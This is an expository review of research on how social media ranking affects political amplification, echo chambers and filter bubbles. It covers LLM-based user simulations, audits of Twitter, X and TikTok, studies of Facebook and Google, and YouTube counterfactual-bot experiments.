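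### Echo chambers without a ranking algorithm

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to simulate 500 users whose backgrounds came from a survey of American voters. At each step, one user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. After 10,000 steps, about 92% of follows were between users with the same political affiliation, and a tenth of the users had 75–80% of all followers.

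Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. But their basic platform selected posts by popularity. Five of the ten posts in each timeline came from followed accounts, and the other five were strangers' posts that had attracted many reposts.

The version that showed strangers' posts in chronological order is a better test. Users were just as separated by party, but attention was far more equal. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 when everyone has the same number and close to 1 when one person has nearly all of them, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. The most popular user averaged 56 followers instead of 203. In this model, then, echo chambers formed without popularity ranking, which accounted for much of the concentration of attention.

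The echo chambers may partly result from bias in how the language model portrays partisans. *LLMs generate structurally realistic social networks but overestimate political homophily* (2024) found that language models consistently exaggerate people's tendency to associate with their own political side. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) compared generated networks with what Americans reported about their own contacts. The amount of political sorting varied with the set-up, and the errors differed between social groups. Larooij and Törnberg got the same general pattern from two other language models, but those could share the bias. They titled their later review *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2026).

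*Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a model in which 2,000 simulated users are distributed at random among 20 online communities. Each user has one of two fixed opinions. Users repeatedly meet ten members of their community and move to another community at random if too few agree with them. The communities become almost completely segregated by opinion, even when users leave only if at most one of the ten agrees with them.

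In an evenly mixed community, the chance of meeting so few allies is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. But each departure leaves the remaining members of that side more isolated and so more likely to leave. Small imbalances therefore grow, as they do in the feed example. When Törnberg added personalization, segregation sometimes fell, because users who met more like-minded people had less reason to leave.

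### Shifting opinion by hiding posts

A platform could also try to change opinion deliberately. Chen and Zaman (2024), in *Shaping opinions in social networks with shadow banning*, calculated how much it could shift opinions by hiding some people's posts from some of their followers. In their model, opinions run from 0 to 1. A reader ignores any post more than 0.1 away from her own opinion and otherwise moves 0.3% of the distance toward it. A post at 0.58 would move a reader from 0.50 to 0.50024.

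Chen and Zaman simulated a platform that calculates each day which links between users and followers to weaken in order to move opinion fastest in a chosen direction. It can cut a link completely, but the average reduction across all links can't exceed 5%. They tested this on two networks of 30,000 real Twitter users, one from the 2016 US presidential election and one from the Gilets Jaunes (yellow vest) protests in France. After a simulated year, average opinion was 9% higher in the American network than it would have been if no links had been weakened, and 12% higher in the French one. When the goal was to drive people apart instead, the variance of opinion was 40% and 60% higher, respectively.

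The bias would be hard to detect by counting demoted accounts. At the start of the simulation, the policy that pushed opinion toward Donald Trump affected slightly more Republicans than Democrats. The policy that favoured the Gilets Jaunes affected the movement's supporters at nearly three times the rate of its opponents.

A platform can shadow-ban Republicans and still move opinion to the right. Suppose three Republicans have opinions of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, where a higher score is further right. To raise the average, the platform hides the first one's posts from the second and the second one's from the third, because those posts would lower the reader's score. It lets through posts going the other way. Two of the three Republicans are shadow-banned, but every post that still arrives moves its reader further right. Chen and Zaman therefore recommend checking which way the hidden posts would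 have moved the people who missed them. To do this, an outsider would need to know which followers missed each post.

These results are not evidence that any platform has done this. In the simulation, the platform knows everyone's opinion and no reader reacts against a post. The policy also has to weaken the links it targets substantially. When Chen and Zaman prevented the platform from weakening any link by more than half, opinion barely changed.

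### Why the models disagree about ranking

Models give conflicting results on whether polarization requires a ranked feed. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' simulations, polarization grows as the platform personalizes more and rewards engagement more. *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (2019) reports a far larger effect, with polarization increasing more than fortyfold when a platform altered 40% of the total strength of users' connections. But Larooij and Törnberg found partisan separation with a chronological feed, and Törnberg found it in a model with no feed.

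The models' predictions differ mainly because each model allows different things to change. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' model, readers can't follow anyone or leave, so any growth in polarization has to come from the order of the list. In Törnberg's basic model, people can only move, so polarization has to come from their movement. On real platforms, both can contribute. "Polarization" also refers to different things across the models, including the articles people click on, the people they associate with and the opinions they hold.

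Predictions also depend on assumptions about how people respond to disagreement. Personalization will polarize people if agreeable posts make them more extreme, but it may do the reverse if hostile posts drive them further apart, because they will see fewer of those posts. *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* cites work by Mäs and Bischofberger which found that the effect largely depends on the assumed process of opinion change. In *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization*, Keijzer and Mäs (2022) argue that both sides of the public debate overlook the complexity of large numbers of people influencing one another.

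Accounting for what people choose to post can also reverse the prediction that showing users like-minded posts increases polarization. In the model in *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026), users misstate their opinions to gain popularity. Showing their posts to like-minded viewers gives them less reason to misstate their opinions and can reduce polarization, but only if the posts have low visibility.

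Real data can make a model's assumptions more plausible, but the result is still not a measurement. D'Ignazi and colleagues observed real clicks, but on short lists they had designed. Chen and Zaman used real follower networks but had to choose how persuasive a post would be. Li and Gao's simulator produced an average of 8.9 replies per tweet, close to the 8.2 in their data. A simulator can match such averages under the existing ranking and still mispredict what people would do under a different one.

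## What audits of live feeds find about amplification

An audit records what a platform shows, so it doesn't depend on guesses about how simulated users behave. Most auditors compare a ranked feed with a chronological one. A platform can do this from its own records, but outsiders have to collect feeds from volunteers or open their own accounts.

### The amplification ratio

Audits usually measure amplification by dividing a type of content's share of the ranked feed by its share of the chronological feed. Researchers usually subtract 1 from this amplification ratio and report the result as a percentage. For example, if right-leaning posts make up 12% of the ranked feed and 10% of the chronological one, their amplification is +20%.

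"Rate" can mean a share of posts, as in this example, or the share of people who see at least one such post. The first can rise without the second. If ranking shows a senator's fans ten of her posts a day instead of one, her share of their feeds rises, but she reaches nobody new.

### Twitter's own experiment

Twitter conducted the largest audit. When the company introduced ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of accounts on the chronological feed, a group that had nearly two million daily active accounts in 2020. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) compared this group with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked feed. They measured how many people in each group saw at least one tweet from a given set each day. A tweet counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

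The study covered 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries, from April to August 2020. The major parties all reached more people through the ranked feed, but the mainstream right gained significantly more than the mainstream left in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Canada. In Germany the difference was not significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking increased the Liberals' reach by 43% and the Conservatives' by 167%. In Britain the figures were 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. Being in government doesn't explain this, since the Conservatives governed Britain but were in opposition in Canada. Parties of the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones.

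When Huszár and colleagues analyzed politicians individually, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Results for individuals and for whole parties can differ because politicians share audiences. Suppose every politician reaches 100 people in the chronological feed and 200 in the ranked feed, an amplification of 100%. Party A's two politicians reach the same 100 people in the chronological feed but two separate groups of 200 in the ranked feed, so the party's reach rises from 100 to 400, an amplification of 300%. Party B's two politicians reach two separate groups of 100 in the chronological feed but the same 200 people in the ranked feed, so the party's reach stays at 200 and its amplification is zero.

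The party results therefore show that Twitter's ranking added more people to the audience for the right's messages than for the left's, but not that it gave a typical right-wing politician a bigger boost than a typical left-wing one.

Huszár and colleagues also examined tweets that linked to American news sites, and the results depended on whose political ratings of the sites they used. With ratings from AllSides, partisan outlets gained more than centrist ones, and the partisan right gained marginally more than the partisan left. With ratings from Ad Fontes Media, the partisan left gained 10.5%, noticeably less than most other categories. The two companies mostly agree about right-wing outlets but disagree about left-wing ones, many of which Ad Fontes considers closer to neutral. Amplification also varied among outlets with the same label. Among those that AllSides puts on the left, ranking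 raised Vox's exposure by 16% and lowered BuzzFeed's by 2%.

Random assignment makes this the strongest design of any amplification audit, though ranking still affected the comparison group indirectly. Its members followed people who used the ranked feed and shared what they found there, and Twitter recommended accounts to both groups. Huszár and colleagues expect this to have made the measured differences too small. The percentages are out of date because X has since rebuilt its ranking system, but they show that the feed already tilted rightward two years before Musk bought the company.

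### What volunteers' feeds add

Twitter's records showed who saw a tweet but not whether they wanted to see it, which Milli and colleagues could ask volunteers directly. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each volunteer's ranked feed while hiding the page, and the researchers obtained the ten newest tweets from followed accounts at the same time. The volunteers then rated all the tweets in random order. The version of the study published in 2025 reports the differences between ratings of the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary in the chronological feed.

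| Volunteers' ratings | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

In the last two rows, volunteers slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the ones a chronological feed would have shown them. Twitter's internal tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets they said they wanted.

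Ranking tweets by what readers say they want solves only part of the problem. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each volunteer's tweets this way, the feed became less angry and less partisan. Most of the improvement came from dropping tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. The pool held only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so a platform with more tweets to choose from might do better.

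The volunteers were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and they rated every tweet instead of scrolling past most of them. They reported their feelings about opponents right after reading single tweets, so their answers are weak evidence of lasting polarization. The finding about anger is stronger because it also appeared when GPT-4, rather than the volunteers, labelled the tweets.

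Both audits measured the combined effect of reordering posts and adding posts from strangers. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of reordering by studying only posts from followed accounts. In September and October 2024 they collected feeds from 715 American X users, matched to the population on ethnicity, gender and party. A language model labelled each post for 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security, and participants described their own values in a survey.

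The posts available from followed accounts matched people's values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. The posts that ranking promoted from that pool ran slightly against their values, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A second study again found a mismatch for Democrats (−0.20), but a tiny positive match for Republicans (0.04). Ranking favoured posts about following rules, security and tradition over posts about caring and protecting nature. But those values are not party positions, and a post that appeals to security can come from the left.

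### Accounts that researchers control

Volunteers' accounts have years of history that the researcher can't see. Sock puppet accounts start with none, so a researcher can give two of them opposite politics and keep everything else the same.

Comparing sock puppet accounts with one another is especially useful on TikTok, where recommendations fill almost the entire main feed and a chronological baseline would mean little. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 experiments with sock puppets in New York, Texas and Georgia. The researchers trained some accounts on Democratic videos and others on Republican ones, then compared what TikTok recommended to each group.

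The Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than the Democratic accounts did, according to PsyPost's *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side. Ibrahim told PsyPost that the skew came mainly from anti-Democratic videos shown to Democratic-leaning accounts, not from a general boost to Republican material.

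These percentages compare two kinds of account within one ranked feed, so they are not amplification ratios and can't be compared with Twitter's. Equal treatment would produce equal percentages only if both sides' videos were equally plentiful and equally watchable. The accounts also followed the researchers' rules, whereas a real Democrat might swipe past an anti-Democratic video or watch it to the end in disgust, and TikTok would treat each response as a different signal.

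Morosini and colleagues tried to make their accounts on X behave less mechanically by having the language model GPT-4o choose each action. They wrote 14 personas from census data and a Pew Research Center classification of American voters. Each account browsed both feeds for up to 24 days, starting on election day, 5 November 2024. The researchers planned to use 1,120 accounts but got data from 826, because many failed X's verification checks at creation.

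| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

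The ranked feed showed more right-leaning posts to both kinds of account, so X was not simply giving each side more of its own politics. A typical account would see about 18 per hundred instead of 15. Toxic posts had the largest percentage increase but rose only from about 4 per hundred to 5. "Polarizing" here means that a post sets social or political groups against each other in a moral conflict.

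In the chronological feed, which serves as the baseline, right-leaning posts outnumbered left-leaning ones by more than two to one, even though eight of the 14 personas lean left. The accounts had chosen whom to follow from X's list of suggestions when they signed up, and they followed almost nobody afterwards. X's suggestions may have leaned right, or conservatives may have posted more after winning the election. Either way, the ratio measures only what ranking added to a feed that already leaned right.

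GPT-4o also behaved unlike a typical user. It opened the replies to 57% of the posts it saw and liked another 6%, while real people react to very few. If it opened replies to posts its persona disliked, X may have treated that as interest, which could account for some of the toxic material sent to left-leaning accounts. The comparison between left and right also rests on only eight left-leaning personas and six right-leaning ones, since running 80 copies of a persona doesn't add different people to the sample.

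Varying age, gender and location had no consistent effect across personas. Of 252 comparisons, 26 were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as expected by chance. This suggests that X responds to these details differently for different kinds of user.

Two other studies found the same general political direction, so that part of the result does not depend on GPT-4o. Efstratiou and colleagues cite an audit by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, who ran 120 sock-puppet accounts on X during the same election and found that right-leaning accounts benefited most from out-of-network posts. The 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues also recorded more conservative content in real users' ranked feeds.

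### From "amplified" to "biased"

People who call a feed politically biased may mean that one side gains more from ranking, that ranking would treat two otherwise identical posts differently because of their politics, or that someone at the company wanted that result. An amplification ratio measures only the gain. Supporting either of the other two claims requires knowing what caused the gain, which could be users' reactions, differences in what the two sides post, a deliberate choice by the platform, or something else.

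X's formula ranks posts higher when they get replies, so users' reactions could produce a large gap in amplification between the parties without any rule about politics. If Democrats argue with Republican posts more than Republicans argue with Democratic ones, the extra replies boost Republican posts.

Epstein and colleagues found some sign that replies could lead X to show Democrats more of what they argue with. The posts that people liked and reposted fitted their values well, but the posts that Democrats replied to ran slightly against their values (−0.07), while those that Republicans replied to fitted slightly (0.06). The evidence is thin, because it comes from 961 reactions by 149 people, and only about 7% of recorded reactions were replies. Epstein and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility that still needs a causal test.

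Popularity is hard to use as evidence because exposure creates it. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi reported in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* that, in early 2023, tweets that never received a like were 88% less visible in volunteers' ranked feeds than in their chronological ones. These tweets may have been ranked low because nobody liked them, or they may have received no likes because their low ranking kept people from seeing them. The audit counted likes weeks after publication, so the counts can't show which came first.

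Efstratiou and colleagues used Milli's data to test the second candidate, what accounts post. For 2,667 accounts, they estimated how the change in an account's visibility between the two feeds related to its politics, posting style, verification status and whether Musk had recently replied to or retweeted it. After controlling for the other factors, they found that leaning left was still associated with a loss of visibility, but found no gain for leaning right.

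Two of the factors explained much of the right's raw advantage. Accounts that posted tweets stirring up conflict gained visibility, and such tweets made up an average of 30% of right-leaning accounts' output, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts. Accounts that Musk had interacted with gained even more. He had interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts in the sample, about twice as many as expected if politics had made no difference, and with 28 left-leaning accounts, about half the expected number. Posting about politics was in itself associated with lower visibility, as was posting links.

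This result does not show that Twitter was fair to the right and the left. If the ranking system lifted accounts that Musk replied to, the platform's owner would have given the right an advantage through his choice of whom to talk to, and adjusting for his replies would remove that advantage from the estimate. It makes more sense to adjust for conflict-stirring, provided the system rewarded it equally on both sides, though one can still object to the reward. The study is also correlational, and Musk may have replied to accounts because they were already becoming prominent. The measure of conflict came from a language model that Efstratiou and colleagues checked against one researcher's reading of 200 tweets.

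Yasir Zaki, Ibrahim's co-author, says that differences in engagement can't explain the skew on TikTok. That makes the simplest version of the first explanation less likely, but it doesn't establish intent, because outsiders can adjust only for what they can see. TikTok says its system gives weight to whether people finish a video, and a video's public page doesn't show how long each viewer watched. If anti-Democratic videos held Democrats' attention unusually well, an audit based on public counts would miss it.

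On X, Morosini and colleagues measured an effect of +30% for right-leaning posts and −22% for left-leaning ones on the accounts' first day, before the accounts had much history. Both gaps were smaller by the end of the first week. The accounts' own behaviour is therefore unlikely to be the main source of the tilt. X may have started new accounts on posts that were popular with other users just after a Republican victory, or its system may have favoured the right for some other reason.

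Internal records would be the easiest way to establish a deliberate choice. Milli and colleagues collected the feeds from 11 to 27 February 2023, the same weeks in which Platformer reported that engineers had multiplied the scores of Musk's tweets. The sharp rise of his account in the ranked feed is consistent with that report, but also with the fact that the volunteers followed him more than any other account and that his tweets drew enormous numbers of reactions.

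The team that audited TikTok had earlier found that YouTube's recommendations leaned left in the United States, as it notes in *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*. That is some reassurance that its method doesn't always find a skew to the right, but a skew in either direction doesn't prove intent. The audits of Twitter and X are strong evidence against the claim that ranking held back the right as a whole in 2020, 2023 or 2024, though they didn't test for hidden demotion of individual accounts.

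### Who gets to see the data

Auditors could separate these explanations far better with the platforms' own logs. To check for a biased model, for example, a researcher could take posts from each side that the model gave a 2% chance of a like and see how often viewers liked them. If the rate were 2% for one side and 4% for the other, the model would be underrating the second side's posts. Outsiders can't run this test without the model's predictions and a record of who saw which posts.

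Researchers have lacked even view counts for most of the history of social media. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, a study of tweets by members of Congress from 2007 to 2019, could not separate what users chose to engage with from what Twitter had shown them, because its researchers didn't know how many people had seen each tweet.

Researchers who work with a platform get better data but must accept its conditions. Before Huszár and colleagues could submit their paper, Twitter's public policy, investor relations, legal and communications teams had to approve it. Those teams asked for no changes, and the researchers knew of no paper that Twitter had ever blocked, but the company could have blocked this one. Its policy staff had already improved the study by pointing out that the first results covered only the United States and Britain.

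Researchers who audit a platform without its permission depend on access that the company can cut off. Milli and colleagues obtained chronological feeds through Twitter's programming interface, and Twitter announced the end of free access to it in the month they ran the study. Morosini and colleagues had to disguise their accounts by imitating the pauses of human browsing and using internet addresses in the right states. They also consulted a law clinic about collecting data against X's terms of service.

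Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give qualifying researchers access to data. Researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and their view counts. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, funding and data security and then sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if it would expose trade secrets or create a serious security risk. The detailed rules for requests for internal data took effect only on 29 October 2025.

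The Commission's early enforcement mostly concerned access to public data. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain such data. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the act, for three breaches. One was obstructing researchers, partly through terms of service that forbade them to collect public data themselves. The other two concerned X's paid blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements.

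Article 40 covers research into systemic risks within the EU, including harm to elections and civic debate. Researchers studying how X treats German parties have a clear claim to data under it, but those who want to use real exposure logs to repeat Morosini's study of American voters may not. The United States has no equivalent law.

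## Whether filter bubbles can be measured

Audits of amplification look for the posts that gain from ranking. To find a filter bubble, researchers have to establish how one-sided each person's feed is and how much of that the software causes. They can measure this in several ways, but two reasonable measures of the same feed can give opposite results.

### Why 129 studies disagree

Of the 129 studies that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 76 supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. Most of the 76 found that like-minded users cluster together, a pattern known as homophily, but did not measure what ranking algorithms showed users.

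A study's method largely predicts its result. Eighty-five of the studies analysed large collections of platform data, usually by mapping who follows, befriends or reposts whom and using software to look for clusters. These studies tended to find echo chambers, while surveys, most of which asked about everything people read and watch, tended not to.

Studies of what people repost and studies of what they see can reach different conclusions about the same people, and both can be right. Suppose 100 liberals and 100 conservatives all see the same twenty posts, ten from each side, and repost only the ones they agree with. A map of the reposts would show two camps with no links between them, while a log of what they saw would show no separation. The result can also depend on which network researchers map. One study in the review found separate camps in the Catalan parliament's network of relations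 on Twitter but not in its retweets.

Platform data also overrepresent the most active and most partisan users. Some network studies estimate people's politics from the network itself and then use those estimates to explain the network, which is circular. Surveys have the opposite weakness, because people forget what they saw and like to say they hear a range of views.

Fifty-four of the studies in the review covered the United States, and Italy came next with ten. American and British studies found echo chambers more often than German, French or Dutch ones. This may be because two-party politics separates people more, or because separation is easier to detect when there are only two camps.

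Researchers who use the term "filter bubble" may be studying different things. Albert, Leysen and colleagues, in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble* (2026), examined 40 empirical studies and found three meanings. In some studies the term meant a narrow set of recommendations, in others a narrowing in what people click on, and in others preferences that grow stronger through repeated exposure. One can easily occur without the others, for example when a platform recommends a wide range of videos to someone who always picks the same kind.

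### Four measures

Most of the evidence on political feeds uses one or more of these:

- The like-minded share is the proportion of political posts in a person's feed that come from that person's own side.
- Separation is the difference between what two groups see, such as Democrats and Republicans.
- The ranking effect is how much ranking adds to either of those figures, beyond what the user's own choices would have produced.
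- Change over time is how much a feed narrows as the platform learns about its user.

The like-minded share is the easiest measure to understand, but a high share can come from a slanted platform as well as a personalized one. If everyone's feed is 70% left-leaning and 30% right-leaning, the like-minded share is 70% for people on the left and 30% for people on the right. Separation is zero, because everyone sees the same mix.

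Only the ranking effect distinguishes a filter bubble from selective exposure. It is also the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe what a user would have chosen on a platform that had never recommended anything. Researchers have to compare the ranked feed with a substitute baseline, such as a chronological feed or everything the user's friends posted, and the result can depend on which baseline they pick.

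### Separation on X in 2023

A simple index of separation needs only two percentages from each feed:

separation = conservative share of political posts seen by group A − conservative share seen by group B

One way to measure a filter bubble is to subtract the percentage of conservative posts in group B's feeds from the percentage in group A's. The difference is 0 when both groups see the same mix and 100 points when group A sees only conservative posts and group B sees none. The figures come from the 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, in which some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds.

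| Feed | Republicans and independents | Democrats | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 52.4% | 5.4% | 47.0 points |
| Ranked | 54.2% | 9.3% | 44.9 points |

Ranking moved both groups' political content to the right, the Democrats' by 3.9 points and the other group's by 1.8, so the gap between them narrowed by 2.1 points. The feed amplified conservative posts while slightly reducing the separation between the groups, so evidence of amplification is not by itself evidence of a filter bubble.

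Nearly all the political posts that weren't conservative were liberal, so the share of like-minded posts fell from about 95% to 91% for Democrats. It rose a little for Republicans and independents, if conservative posts count as like-minded for all of them.

This calculation is only illustrative. Gauthier and colleagues did not compute the index or test whether a drop of 2.1 points could be due to chance. They also grouped independents with Republicans, which probably makes the gap between committed partisans look smaller than it is. The direction of the drop is plausible, since Efstratiou and colleagues' measure of partisan sorting was also lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one in February 2023.

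Posts by political activists were an exception to the overall figures, because ranking gave a bigger boost to activists who agreed with the user, for both groups. A Democrat's feed could therefore contain more conservative posts in total while the activists in it became more uniformly liberal.

The table shows 47 points of separation between the groups in the chronological feed. Most of the separation existed before any ranking, because the groups followed different accounts. Some of those follows may have come from earlier recommendations, but the index cannot show how many.

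### Friends, ranking and clicks on Facebook

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) used Facebook's own records to make the first large measurement of how much friendships, feed ranking and clicks each filter out news from the other political side. It tracked political news for 10.1 million users over six months, comparing what their friends shared, what ranking then put in their feeds and what they clicked on. Friendships and clicks filtered out more news from the other side than ranking did.

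That result is still the standard argument against blaming the algorithm, but the stages affect each other. Facebook's ranking learns from clicks, so a user who stops clicking on conservative articles will later see fewer of them. A comparison of stages attributes that loss to the ranking, although the user's behaviour triggered it. The opposite error can occur when Facebook recommends a friend and the comparison counts the friendship as the user's choice.

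*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, using combined data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election. Liberal and conservative audiences were already highly separated in the political news they could have seen, more separated in what they did see, and more still in what they reacted to. The separation was also lopsided, because a substantial part of the news on Facebook had an almost entirely conservative audience.

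The rise from what was available to what people saw is the best evidence in these records that Facebook's feed narrows political news. It isn't purely an effect of ranking, though, because what people see also depends on when they open the app and how far they scroll.

Solomon Messing, who worked on the 2015 study, disputes that this amounts to a filter bubble. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, he cites Meta's experiment with chronological feeds in the same election, which found that Facebook's ranking showed people less political content from like-minded sources than a chronological feed did. So ranking appears to increase separation compared with all the news available to a user, but to reduce the like-minded share compared with a chronological feed. These findings don't contradict each other, because they use different measures and baselines, but citing only one can make Facebook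 seem either responsible for separation or not.

Messing also argues that many studies understate the separation between liberals and conservatives by giving every article from a news site the same political score. For example, if a newspaper publishes one article that only liberals read and another that only conservatives read, counting by newspaper makes the two groups' reading habits look identical, even though they read none of the same articles. González-Bailón and colleagues reported figures for both whole sites and individual links, so readers can see how much difference the choice makes.

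### What search engines add

Search is a useful comparison because people tell the software what they want. Robertson and colleagues recorded the results Americans got from Google and the news they went on to visit, in 2018 and 2020, for *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022). Differences in the partisanship of the results were small and inconsistent, and partly reflected people's own search terms and demographics.

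The news people chose to visit differed more consistently. After adjusting for those factors, Robertson and colleagues found that strong Republicans visited news that was further right than independents' by 0.10 on the study's partisanship score in 2018 and by 0.08 in 2020. Strong Democrats visited news that was further left by 0.10 in 2018 but by only 0.03 in 2020. Strong Republicans also appeared to get more unreliable news in their search results in 2018, but that difference did not hold after adjusting for demographics and search terms.

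Adjusting for search terms makes sense if the aim is to isolate Google's contribution, since users write the terms. But even if the study finds no bias in Google's ranking, people may still get unbalanced information, because a search for "stolen election proof", for example, already narrows the results.

*Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) measured how politically mixed each news site's visitors were. On a political scale from 0 to 10, the average variance among visitors was 2.92 when they arrived without Google and 3.59 when they came through a Google search, which means a typical spread of roughly 1.7 and 1.9 points. Search therefore brought in a slightly more mixed audience. However, a mixed audience doesn't guarantee that any one visitor reads a politically mixed range of news.

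A 2016 study by Flaxman, Goel and Rao had already shown that these measures can conflict. It used browsing records collected through Microsoft's Bing toolbar. Hartmann and colleagues cite it as having detected echo chambers that form through selective exposure, while the Reuters Institute cites it as evidence that search engines and social media make news use more diverse. The findings give both readings some support, because the study linked social media and search to a greater political distance between readers and also to more reading from the side each reader liked less.

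An invented example shows how social media can move people's average reading further apart while exposing them to more articles from the other side. Suppose each article has a score from −2 for far left to +2 for far right. Without social media, a conservative reads only articles at +1 and a liberal only articles at −1, so their averages are 2 points apart. On social media, the conservative reads three articles at +2 and one at −1, and the liberal reads three at −2 and one at +1. Their averages are now 2.5 points apart, although a quarter of each person's reading comes from the other side.

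### Imitating real viewers on YouTube

Some of the most alarming claims about recommendations concerned YouTube, which critics said led viewers step by step to extremist videos. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), a study led by Homa Hosseinmardi, analyzed the browsing of 309,813 Americans. On average, radical viewing did not increase over time or during long sessions, and people who watched radical videos also tended to read similar material elsewhere on the web. These findings suggested that viewers already had these interests when they came to YouTube.

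The browsing records showed what people watched but not what YouTube had recommended. To separate the two, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues built automated accounts that imitated real viewers and then stopped imitating them (*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, 2024).

The researchers took 125 viewing histories from an American panel, 32 from centrist viewers and 93 from people who watched a lot of far-right news. For each history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations instead: one always took the top sidebar video, one a random sidebar video, and one a random homepage video. If the accounts that relied on recommendations ended up with more partisan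 videos than the real viewer, YouTube would be pushing people toward the extremes.

They ended up with less partisan videos. The difference was small for centrists, but it grew with the amount of far-right material in the viewer's history. Each far-right video among the first 60 increased the difference by about 0.002 to 0.003 on the partisanship score. Thirty more would therefore increase it by 0.06 to 0.09, about as much as the normal variation between videos (0.08). A smaller test with far-left viewers gave similar results.

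This is strong evidence against the claim that a passive viewer drifts toward extremism, at least on the YouTube of early 2023. It is weaker evidence that recommendations don't help committed partisans find extremist videos. If one in every five sidebar videos were far-right and a viewer always picked that one, far-right videos would make up 20% of what the random account watched and 100% of what the real viewer watched. YouTube would then appear to have a moderating effect under this method. Hosseinmardi and colleagues would attribute the difference to the viewer's preferences, which is reasonable, but a critic may still object that YouTube supplied every far-right video the viewer watched.

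The distinction also helps explain why sock-puppet audits have reached harsher conclusions. One study in Hartmann and colleagues' review found that YouTube's recommendations amplified extreme material, while Reddit's and Gab's did not. An audit of that kind can show that accounts which watch extreme videos are recommended more of them, but not whether a real person with the same history would have watched even more without the recommendations.

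A second experiment tested how quickly viewers can leave a filter bubble by watching something else. Accounts played either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist ones, however long the earlier history had been. They faded more slowly from the homepage, especially after the longer history, and a few still appeared there after 90 centrist videos.

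The experiments covered only desktop viewing, and the accounts ran through months of viewing in two or three days. The experiments also took place after YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019, which the company said cut viewing of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50 to 70%. Nobody can now rerun the test on the older system, so the early reports of radicalization may have been wrong or may have described how YouTube worked before the change.

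Researchers have also built narrow feeds on purpose. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) describes experiments in which people chose from four YouTube videos at a time. In the slanted version, three of the four mostly matched the politics of the last video watched, and in the balanced version two did. Short exposure had little effect on polarization, so confirming that a filter bubble exists would not by itself establish harm.

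### Narrowing over time on short-video apps

TikTok and similar apps learn users' interests quickly because people watch so many videos. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites research by Baumann and colleagues, which found that TikTok often amplifies videos matching a user's interests within about 200 recommendations. The paper also cites a median of about 90 videos a day. At that rate, a user would see 200 videos in a little over two days.

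Studies of narrowing usually sort videos into subjects and calculate the entropy of the mix:

H = −Σ f ln f

Here f is each subject's share of the feed. When four subjects have 25% each, H is 1.39, the maximum for four. If one grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, H falls to 0.94, or 68% of the maximum. A simpler measure, the number of subjects that appear, would not detect this change because it would stay at four.

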